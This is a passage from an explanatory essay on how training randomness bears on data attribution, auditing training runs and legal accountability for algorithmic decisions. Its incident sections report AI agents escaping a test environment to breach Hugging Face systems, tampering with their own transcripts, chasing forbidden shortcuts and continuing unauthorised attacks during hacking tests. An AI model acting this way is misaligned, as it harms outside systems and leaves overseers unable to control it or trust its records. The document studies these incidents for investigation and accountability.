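where *m* is any measurement of the finished model, such as its score for a particular loan applicant. The definition assumes that each dataset leads to one model. But the score also varies with the seed, and the effect of a single example can be much smaller than that variation.

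Suppose leaving out one loan record would change an applicant's score by 0.01 on average, and scores from runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.1. If someone trains one model with the record and one without it, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14, which is 14 times the effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 47% of such comparisons will get the direction of the effect wrong. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 800 runs with the record and 800 without it.

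Using the same seed for both runs may not help. Removing a record slightly changes the training process, and in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing the last digit of one initial weight altered the result about as much as changing the seed. The comparison would show what happens when that record is missing from that run, but most of the difference could come from training amplifying a tiny disturbance rather than from what the record contained.

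Researchers who want direct evidence of a training example's effect train many models. To test its attribution method, *LoRIF* (2026) uses 50 seeds and 50 training examples from a small set of texts. For each seed, it compares a model trained on all the data with 50 models, each trained without one of those examples, which takes 2,550 training runs in total. That many runs of a large model would be too expensive, so most attribution methods try to estimate the effect without retraining.

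### Attribution for a single run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, deal with the variation by fixing every random choice. They first split the error of any prediction into two parts. If *f* is the true result of training on a given dataset, f̂ is the prediction and E means the average over training runs, then

E[(f̂ − *f*)²] = (f̂ − E[*f*])² + E[(*f* − E[*f*])²].

A better method can reduce the first term on the right. The second term is the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data alone. In the loan example, the second term is 0.1², or 0.01, which is a hundred times the square of the effect. If every random choice is fixed, each dataset gives only one result, so this term is zero.

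MAGIC gives each training example a weight, 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is left out. It calculates the rate at which the model's output changes when each weight changes very slightly, and assumes that rate holds all the way down to 0. If the rates for two loan records are 0.03 and −0.01, leaving out both should change the output by −0.03 + 0.01, or −0.02. The method calculates these rates by working backwards through the whole training run and adding up each example's contribution at every step.

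In one test, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained an image network. MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. In a test that fine-tuned a language model with two billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. Those methods aim to predict the average over many runs, so testing them on one particular run puts them at a disadvantage.

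Explaining each output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so the method requires a lot of compute when there are many outputs to explain. Its predictions also become less accurate as more data is removed, because a straight line is a good approximation only for small changes.

A more basic limit is that the method requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the example weights have fairly regular effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training the network for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity fades soon after the start of training. But the method then can't measure the influence of the examples used in those early steps.

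MAGIC also needs the network's state at every training step. It saves some of these states and recomputes the others, so it works only if the run can be retraced. If a developer has lost the seed or trained with nondeterministic arithmetic, an investigator can apply MAGIC to a new run, but the result will be about the new model. So premise 5 of the argument for worry, that auditing a system requires being able to recreate it, is close to correct for questions about how particular data affected a particular model.

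Even with a perfect record of training, the effect of leaving out an example depends on what leaving it out means. MAGIC keeps the example's place in its batch but gives the example no weight. If the developer had never collected the example, another might have taken its place, or every later example might have moved up by one. Each of these is a different run, and when training is sensitive to small changes, they could lead to quite different models.

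### Attribution across many runs

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the variation between training runs as part of what needs explaining. They regard training as drawing one model at random from the distribution of models that a dataset could produce, and they define a training example's influence as the difference it makes to that distribution.

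The average is only one way to measure that difference. Suppose a model scores 5 on some test with every seed, but without a certain example half the runs would score 0 and half would score 10. The average is 5 in both cases, so comparing only the averages would miss the example's effect, which is to stop the score from depending on the seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore also measure the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

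They found such cases in small experiments. In one, a network learned to fit a curve through a set of points. Removing one point changed the average prediction the most, while removing the point next to it changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. They also used the method to find training images of handwritten digits that increased variation between runs, and retraining without those images reduced it.

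This view also changes how to judge earlier attribution methods. Researchers had reported that influence functions, the best-known family of these methods, failed to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that a poor match is expected when one example has a tiny effect and results vary a lot between runs. A method can correctly describe the distribution of results even if it can't predict the result of the next run.

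Attribution methods also involve chance, as sparse autoencoders do. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates this noise from the noise of retraining. Running an attribution method several times and averaging the scores reduces the method's own noise, but the retrained models used to check those scores still vary. Researchers usually test each retrained model on many questions, so one unusual retraining run can affect all of those results at once. Adding more retrained models therefore helps more than adding more questions.

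### What an investigator can find out

The bank could use the distributional approach to find out whether a set of old loan records makes models trained this way more likely to reject certain applicants, or makes their decisions more erratic. If so, the bank would have a good reason to remove the records before training the next model. The approach doesn't require the original seed, only the data, the training recipe and enough computing power to train or approximate a number of models. It can't show that the records caused a particular model to reject a particular applicant, because some runs might have rejected the applicant without them.

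MAGIC could address that narrower question if the bank can retrace its training run. But the result might not apply to any other run, so it is a weak basis for deciding how to train the next model. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging single-run results over many seeds also gives the average effect, but no one can recover a single run's result from that average.

Neither approach is possible without the training data, even for someone who has the random seed. People who have only the published weights can test whether a model relies on an applicant's address, but they can't determine which loan records caused it to do so.

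## Auditing by re-running training, and the alternatives

Premise 5 is that auditing a system requires someone to be able to recreate it, but "audit" can mean several things. An auditor may test the finished model, for instance to see whether a bank's model treats equally qualified applicants alike. Or they may check the training process, for instance whether the bank trained the model on the loan records it declared. An investigator may also want to know what happened in a single incident.

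Testing a finished model requires a copy of it. Investigating an incident requires records of what happened and often a copy of the model. The main reason to re-run training is to check the training process, and re-running a small part of it may be enough.

### How long a test result lasts

An auditor can estimate how often the bank's model makes unjustified refusals even if the random seed used in training has been lost. Suppose the auditor gives the model 300 randomly chosen applications and finds no unjustified refusals. If the model made such refusals in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably below 1%.

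The result applies only to the weights that the auditor tested. If the bank retrains the model, even with the same data and recipe, the new version may behave differently on unusual applications, as McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERTs did on unusual sentences. The auditor then has to repeat the tests. This takes little work for 300 automated tests, but a lot if experts have to judge every answer or if the model changes every few hours, as Cursor's Composer does.

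Careful auditors therefore name the models they assess. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review agrees with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that catastrophic risks from the "July 15th models" were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings cover only the July 15th models, so a model trained in August would need a new assessment.

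### Checking a training run in pieces

The obvious way to find out which loan records the bank used is to repeat the whole training run and compare the final weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, argues that this is unworkable because repeating the run would take as much computing power as the original, and developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings.

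*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed re-running only parts of the training. One purpose was to let the owner of a stolen model prove they had trained it, since a thief who took only the final weights would have no record of the earlier ones. Later researchers adapted the method to check what a developer had trained on. A full version has five steps.

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the code and the random seed by publishing a digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the original.
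2. During training, the developer regularly saves complete checkpoints and records which batches of data the model saw between them.
3. The developer publishes fingerprints of the checkpoints.
4. The auditor picks some segments at random, where a segment is the training between one checkpoint and the next.
5. For each chosen segment, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

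Suppose the bank secretly used extra loan records in 50 of 1,000 training segments, or 5%. Re-running any of those segments with the recorded batches won't reproduce the next checkpoint. One random check has a 95% chance of missing the false segments, and the chance that 60 checks all miss them is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment by repeating 6% of the training.

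Random checks are much less likely to catch a developer who cheats rarely. If only one of 1,000 segments is false, 60 checks have a 6% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take 950 checks. One segment could be enough to insert a hidden behaviour, so it makes sense for the auditor to check any suspicious-looking segments as well as the random sample.

Shorter segments reduce the amount of training an auditor has to re-run. With 10,000 segments, 60 checks would cover only 0.6% of the training and would still have a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 5% of the segments. But the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with eight billion weights, a checkpoint takes up about 80 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes and its two running averages take four bytes each. A thousand checkpoints would take up 80 terabytes, and ten thousand would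 take up 800 terabytes.

This method largely avoids the problem of sensitive dependence because each check starts from a saved checkpoint, so a tiny difference can grow over only one segment of training.

### Committing before the draw

The order of the steps matters because a developer who knew which segments the auditor would check could run those honestly and fake the rest. The original proof-of-learning scheme used a rule of thumb to choose segments. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, later papers showed how to fake training records that passed the original checks.

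*SciCheck* (2026), a framework in which one scientist verifies another's training run, makes the draw unpredictable. At the end of each pass through the data, the scientist training the model builds a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints of that pass's checkpoints in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one fingerprint is left. With 1,000 checkpoints, someone who has the final fingerprint needs only about ten others to confirm that any one checkpoint belongs to the set.

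The scientist records the final fingerprint on a public ledger that grows in blocks. A number derived from the next block, which doesn't exist yet, then determines which segments the verifier will check. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest, so the disk needs room for at most one pass's checkpoints and the segments already drawn. This saves a lot of storage, but nobody can check the deleted segments if a new suspicion arises later.

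The seed must also be fixed in advance, because the order of the training data alone can steer what a model learns. Publishing a fingerprint of the seed shows that the developer didn't change it later, though the developer could have tried many seeds in private first. One remedy is to combine the developer's seed with a public random number released only after the developer has committed to the data and code.

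A committed seed also lets the auditor check the starting weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would license training data, warns that a developer could first train a model on private data and then continue on the trust's data. Every later segment could pass when re-run, but if the developer claims to have started from random weights, the auditor can generate those weights from the seed and compare them with the first checkpoint. If nobody recorded the seed, the auditor can only judge whether the first checkpoint looks random.

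### Why a tolerance weakens the check

If rounding differs between the two runs, an honest segment won't end at exactly the recorded weights, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid training log as one in which every step satisfies

*d*(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ ε.

Here θᵢ stands for the weights at one point in the log, *x*ᵢ for the data used next, and *g* for the training rule. The function *d* measures the distance between the recorded weights and those the auditor calculates, and ε is the largest distance the auditor will accept.

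Suppose an honest segment moves the weights by a distance of 10, and rounding puts the auditor's result up to 0.1 away from the recorded one. To leave a margin, the auditor accepts any difference up to 0.2. A dishonest developer can then shift the weights by 0.1 in every segment without failing a check. Over 1,000 segments, these shifts add up to 100 if they all go in the same direction and later training doesn't undo them. That is as far as ten honest segments would move the weights in a straight line.

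*SciCheck* divides the mismatch by the distance the weights moved during the segment. In this example, the mismatch from honest training is at most 1% of that distance. A relative limit is useful because training steps usually get smaller towards the end of a run, when a fixed limit could allow a change as large as the movement over a whole segment.

Distance is also a crude measure because it reduces a long list of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes this point while examining whether a company could use a training log to prove that it had removed someone's data from a model.

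Different data can also produce almost the same change in the weights. Suppose one batch contains two examples that would change a weight by 2 and 4, while another contains examples that would change it by 1 and 5. The average change is 3 in both cases. Matching the changes to billions of weights is much harder, but the match only has to fall within the tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* calls this forgeability. A developer accused of using someone's data could produce a log that lists other data and still passes the check.

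*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way for developers to prove which seed they had committed to, and a test that looks for traces of recent data. A model usually does slightly better for a while on examples it has just trained on. An auditor can look for this advantage by running a checkpoint on the examples that the log lists for the preceding segment, which takes much less computing power than training. In the paper's experiments, the procedures caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning. But this test can't reveal data that the developer left off the list unless the auditor already suspects what it was.

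### Removing the tolerance

More recent methods try to make the auditor's result match the original exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer and the auditor calculate at a higher precision than the model needed and then round the results. This usually removes tiny differences between chips. If one chip gets 2.3100 and another gets 2.3102, both round to 2. But values close to a rounding boundary, such as 2.4999 and 2.5001, can still round in different directions. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

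They used this method to reproduce training exactly on three types of NVIDIA chip. Their largest model was a GPT-2 with 117 million weights, which is very small by current standards. They report that the method needs much less storage and time than cryptographic proofs, which let someone confirm a calculation without repeating it but are difficult to scale up.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different situation, in which a customer pays outside companies to train a model but doesn't trust them. The customer gives the same job to more than one company. If the results differ, a referee finds where the calculations first disagree and works out who is right. The referee searches by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints, so 1,000 checkpoints take about ten comparisons. This method guarantees a correct result if at least one company is honest, but the customer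 has to pay for the whole job at least twice.

The referee works only if honest companies get results that match in every bit, so Arun and colleagues fixed the order of additions on every type of chip. They call the overhead practical. Their employer, Gensyn, later used this approach to train Open-1B at about a fifth of the usual speed. If ordinary training takes 100 units of chip time, training at that speed takes 500 and a 6% audit takes another 30. The developer therefore does most of the extra computation, even if no audit takes place.

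Judging by DeepSeek's account of its deterministic routines, exactness adds much less overhead if the auditor uses the same type of chip as the developer. An auditor working on the developer's premises could use the same machines and wouldn't need to take the data or weights away. That would also reduce the concern in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that developers may hesitate to reveal their training records for commercial reasons. But the auditor would need some assurance that the developer hadn't tampered with the machines.

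In reinforcement learning, an auditor can trust the model's logged answers and rewards and check only whether training on them produces the recorded weights. To check whether the model wrote those answers, the auditor must also regenerate them from the checkpoint, which requires a record of the random choices and the same rounding.

Repeating a training run wouldn't help answer some questions about how a company develops AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses non-public company data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can't fully check such an assessment, even if training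 runs can be repeated exactly.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose model was responsible, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI and METR published separate reports in August, both based mainly on records.

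METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

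Even with the model, an exact replay would have been nearly impossible. About 1,200 agents had influenced one another, so the timing of their messages mattered as well as their random choices. They had also used outside systems that have since changed, and nobody would repeat an attack on a real company to check the details. The investigators could still establish who did what, in what order, and what reasons the agents gave.

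How reliable such an account is depends on how complete the records are. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that these covered about 30% of the relevant activity and provided a larger set. To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages, identified only the likely agent for six, and couldn't trace the remaining one. They estimate that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The gaps came partly from resets that had erased recent activity.

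The agents had also altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the alterations that the investigators found were small tests. Replaying the models would probably not have exposed these alterations, because the commands the models appeared to issue were not always the ones the computer carried out. Logs that the agents can't access are better protection against such tampering.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it, using credits worth about $400,000. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. METR found errors in the analysis agents' work and couldn't rule out that they had presented a misleading picture. OpenAI still has access to the records, so someone could repeat this part of the investigation with another model or with human readers.

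OpenAI's technical report also uses logs to look for causes. The hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. This supports OpenAI's view that impossible tasks drove many agents to look for forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. Running the model with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. The test measures a tendency in similar situations, which is more useful for prevention than a replay of one incident would have been.

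### Restarting a model partway through an incident

A transcript records what a model did once. To find out what it would usually do in the same situation, an investigator needs a working copy of the model. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during hacking tests, Anthropic's researchers replayed three of the incidents. They restarted the models from points in the transcripts and let them continue with new random choices, the equivalent of Blount's replays with frozen bacteria.

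In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real, but in most of the new continuations it kept attacking. Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Someone who had only the transcript, or an exact replay of it, would have judged the model too favourably.

The researchers also changed the evidence that the models saw. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

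These experiments changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. After further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls for more work of this kind, which it names "model forensics", to find out whether a model caused harm by mistake or on purpose. The essay notes that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up harmless explanations. Anthropic's investigation found an explanation that was not harmless, which is a good reason not to decide in advance what such work will find.

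Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems because this setting really was a simulation.

### Tracing an incident back to training

After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for investigations that also look for root causes. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Its own investigation of the breach didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

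OpenAI searched the logs of past training runs and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during one run that contributed to the main model, and that such attempts had sometimes earned rewards. Anthropic searched for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and found no definitive cause. The behaviour appeared in the training logs but didn't become more frequent during training, and adding more training tasks designed to improve the model's conduct reduced it.

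Investigators can learn from logs that a behaviour was rewarded and became more common, but not what the model would have been like without those rewards. Re-running training is most useful in an incident investigation for finding that out. A developer who suspects a group of training tasks could return to a checkpoint from before the model saw them, then continue training several times with the tasks and several times without them.

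Suppose the tasks raise the rate of misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, and the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 7 points, so the effect would probably be detectable. This test needs far fewer runs than the 1,600 needed for one loan record in the earlier example, because the suspected effect is much larger.

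These runs require the old checkpoint, the training tasks and the recipe, but they don't have to match the original bit for bit. If the developer has deleted the checkpoint, the experiment has to start from an earlier one, or from random weights, which would cost far more.

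## Accountability when a result cannot be repeated

Auditing establishes facts about a system, while accountability requires someone to answer for a decision. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable if it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose penalties. If a bank's model turns down an applicant who then sues, the bank is the actor and the court is the forum. Premise 5 implies that the bank can't properly answer to the court unless someone can recreate the model.

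### How misconduct can hide behind chance

The best argument for this view concerns cheating. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that any outcome a random process could have produced looks consistent with the process's design. If an agency decided cases by tossing a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100, nobody could show that a decision based on tails was improper, because tails does sometimes come up. A corrupt official could claim to have tossed tails in a friend's case, or could toss the coin many times in advance and then arrange the cases so that the friend's case gets tails.

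Computers make this kind of cheating much easier. A drum of numbered balls produces only a few results an hour, but an official can run a lottery program thousands of times in minutes and announce only the run they like. If the official's friend has a 1% chance of winning each run, the chance that the friend wins at least one of 500 secret runs is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Publishing the program and the list of entrants wouldn't expose the fraud, because the announced result did come from that program and list.

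Kroll and colleagues first propose recording the seed, so that anyone with the program and the inputs can repeat the decision exactly. But the official could still try many seeds in secret, so the agency must also publish commitments to the program and the inputs before anyone draws the seed. Like the published fingerprints described earlier, a commitment lets people check later that nobody has changed a file, without revealing its contents.

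The seed has to come from a source the agency doesn't control, such as a public draw. Several parties who distrust one another can also produce a seed together. For example, three parties could each commit to a digit, reveal their digits, add them up and keep the last digit of the total. If they chose 7, 4 and 5, the result would be 6. Every result is equally likely as long as at least one party chooses at random. The agency must also fix the order of the cases in advance, because someone who knows the coming random numbers could place a friend's case where it would get a favorable one.

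### A visa lottery that applicants could check

Kroll and colleagues apply this remedy to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent resident visas each year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. The State Department groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order and takes the number it needs from the top. Some applicants suspect the lottery favours friends of the US government, and winners can face reprisals from people who see a win as proof of secret collaboration. Programming errors also led the department to initially announce incorrect results for the 2012 lottery.

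The software appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would have picked different winners. Publishing all the applications would not have made the result repeatable, and it would have exposed the applicants. The proposed redesign has four steps.

1. The department publishes a commitment to its software well in advance, and a commitment to all the applications before the draw.
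2. A public ceremony or a group of independent organisations produces the seed, perhaps combined with numbers that applicants put on their forms.
3. The department runs the program with that seed and announces the winners.
4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed program and applications lead to the announced result, without revealing the applications.

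In a dispute, a court can order the department to open the commitments and repeat the draw. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the department could still add fake applications and give any places they win to people it favours. Preventing this requires further techniques, such as those developed for electronic voting. The redesign also can't make an old lottery checkable if nobody recorded its random numbers.

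This is a strong case for being able to repeat a trained model's decision, but that requires only a copy of the weights, the input and any seed used to generate the answer, not retraining. The argument extends to repeating the training when a developer can gain by choosing among runs. A bank could train 100 equally accurate models with different seeds, deploy the one that is harshest on some group of applicants, and blame the result on chance.

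If the bank had committed to a training seed in advance, that would prevent this, but it would also prevent the bank from choosing the fairest of the 100 models, which a regulator might well want. Choosing among runs isn't cheating in itself, because training uses chance only to find good weights, whereas a lottery depends on chance to be fair. Kroll and colleagues say that anyone assessing a randomised process should ask why it needs randomness. For the bank's model, that suggests requiring a record of all 100 runs and the reason for choosing one of them, rather than requiring the bank to keep the first run.

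### Judging the whole range of possible models

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) argues that legal scholars concentrate too much on single models and their error rates. It defines nondeterminism much as earlier sections did, and stochasticity as the special case in which probability theory can describe the outcomes. Shuffling the training examples is stochastic, because every order is equally likely. When a software library selects the fastest routine during the run, the result may also change, but not according to any known probabilities, so the paper classes this as nondeterministic but not stochastic.

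The distinction matters in Cooper and colleagues' dispute with the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman wrote that an algorithm gives the same result whenever it runs on the same inputs, and that an algorithm with some randomness is still reproducible "at a higher level of abstraction", which resembles the statistical reproducibility described in earlier sections. Cooper and colleagues reply that the claim fits a finished model but not the procedure that produces it. Probability theory can describe the seeded part of training, but it offers no guarantees about the effects of hardware and software.

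Qian and colleagues repeatedly trained models with the same seed and data. Measures of the models' fairness varied by up to 12.6%, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold for fairness that another did not.

That is good evidence that a recorded seed may not be enough, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Repeated training can produce a stable distribution of results even if nobody can derive it from theory, and researchers can check whether it is stable by training more models. Cooper and colleagues accept that this kind of nondeterminism comes from current tools and isn't essential to machine learning. Developers such as DeepSeek have since reported removing it with little overhead.

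One proposal is to judge a training process by the range of models it could produce. Suppose a bank repeats its training many times. Across the resulting models, Ana's credit score averages 650 and Ben's averages 680, each with a standard deviation of 20. If the scores follow a bell curve and the bank lends to anyone above 670, about 16% of the models would approve Ana and 69% would approve Ben. If the bank's actual model rejects both, Ben has much better grounds to say he was unlucky.

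A court could use such figures to decide whether the process was consistent enough to justify using any of its models. The bank could produce them without the original seed, which counts against premise 5. But they don't show whether the refusal was right, since Ben might be a bad risk even if most of the models would approve him. Cooper and colleagues present the approach as a supplement to the study of individual decisions. It is also practical only for models that take little compute to retrain, which includes many credit models but excludes the largest language models.

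### Chance as an excuse

Developers can excuse a model's mistakes by saying that chance shaped it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, including the habit of blaming the computer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she later wrote with Cooper and others, describes randomness as another scapegoat. Changing the order of the training examples can have a surprisingly large effect on how a tumour-detection model performs. If the released model misses a tumour, its developers may attribute the mistake to chance.

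Developers can make the same excuse using an error rate. If they promised 94% accuracy and delivered it, they may say that a missed tumour falls within the expected 6%. But the developers chose how many models to train, how to test them and which one to release, and a hospital chose to rely on it. None of those choices was random, and all of them could have left a record. So even if step 4 is right that nobody can recreate the model, someone may still be responsible for the harm.

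Nissenbaum and her co-authors also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", because only people and organisations can be accountable. That seems a little unfair to Kroll and colleagues, who use the phrase as their title but intend their methods to show what officials did.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

In 2014, seven Houston teachers and their union sued the school district over scores that the teachers couldn't check. The district used these scores in decisions about bonuses and dismissals. They came from EVAAS, a statistical system made by the software company SAS. The system predicted pupils' test results from their earlier ones and attributed the difference between predicted and actual results to their teachers. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the use of privately developed algorithms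 to dismiss teachers as a new question for courts in that region.

The union argued that teachers facing dismissal had a right to see the evidence in enough detail to show that it was mistaken. According to Courthouse News, SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and wouldn't share them even with the district. Judge Stephen Smith said a score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to faults in the code. He let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go ahead.

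Correcting a known mistake was difficult too. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, reproduces an explanation that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to re-run the analysis for the whole district, and could change every other teacher's report. In a much simpler system, suppose five teachers' scores are their pupils' average gains minus the average for all five classes. Raising one class's gain by 10 points raises the overall average by 2, so the other four teachers lose 2 points each, though their own pupils' results haven't changed. The judge called the district's system a house of cards, and noted that a teacher couldn't verify one score without the data behind all of them.

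Of the legal cases discussed here, this one gives premise 5 the most support. The scores came from an analysis of the whole district, so checking one thoroughly meant repeating that analysis. But the teachers' problem was secrecy and cost, not chance, since SAS could presumably have repeated the calculation at any time.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court made a final ruling on the teachers' claim. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement* describes a narrower promise not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. This promise comes close to a duty to make results repeatable, but it binds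 only one school district.

### DNA figures that change from run to run

Unlike in the Houston case, some software that courts rely on gives different results for the same data because of chance. Crime-scene samples often contain DNA from several people, and programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele work out which combinations of genetic types could explain a sample. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the programs explore them at random, spending more time on the better explanations. They report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated stranger did.

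In a simplified example, a program examines one place in the genome and gives 70% of the weight to the suspect's genetic type, which 5% of people have. It gives the other 30% to a type that 10% of people have. The likelihood ratio is

0.70 / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 10.8.

If a second run gives weights of 72% and 28%, the ratio is about 11.3. The program multiplies together the ratios from many places. If 20 of them changed by this much in the same direction, the total would change by a factor of about 2.4, though in practice many of the changes would cancel out.

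In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), STRmix calculated that the DNA on a gun was 49 million times more probable if it included the defendant's. The trial judge excluded this evidence, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision because it found the method reliable enough for a jury to hear about. Dividing 49 million by 2.4 still leaves about 20 million, which would mean much the same to a jury. Variation between runs matters more when the ratio is close to 1, or to the level at which a laboratory calls a result inconclusive.

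In *State v. Pickett*, also in 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant's experts be given access to TrueAllele's source code, with protection for trade secrets. These disputes were about whether the method was reliable and whether the defence could examine it, not about whether two runs gave identical results.

Fixing the seed would make the reported figure repeatable, but no more accurate. It could mislead a jury by hiding how much the figure depends on the random search. The cheating that Kroll and colleagues describe would also remain possible, since a laboratory could run the program ten times and report only the highest ratio. A rule that fixes the number of runs in advance and requires the laboratory to disclose every result would address both problems.

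### Human decisions cannot be re-run either

An obvious objection to premise 5 is that people are accountable for decisions that nobody can repeat. A bank can't return a loan officer to the state of mind in which she refused an applicant and have her decide again. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. The evidence on normal activity in the whole brain is ambiguous, but the review concludes that nobody could completely predict a person's behaviour, even with the best possible knowledge of their brain. Courts still hold people responsible, based on records, witnesses and the reasons those people give.

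Cooper, Frankle and De Sa acknowledge that different judges may also decide similar cases differently, and that one judge may do so on different days. But they argue that the law treats this inconsistency as a fault to be reduced, and requires people to explain their decisions and face questions about them. An organisation that uses a model can meet the same requirement if it has kept the right records.

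Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, develop this idea from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body's decision look at the whole process, from before the decision to its consequences. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations, public or private, to keep records that allow a similar review of automated decisions. The records should cover why the organisation commissioned the system, how it chose the training data and tested the model, how it made individual decisions, and what happened afterwards.

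They warn about "unwitting opacity", which arises when people fail to record something because they don't realise it will matter. A random seed can be lost this way, but so can the reason for choosing a dataset, and replaying the training run would not recover that reason. They also warn that too much information can hide what is relevant. A court would probably learn more from a two-page memo on why the bank used certain old loan records than from a complete log of billions of weight changes.

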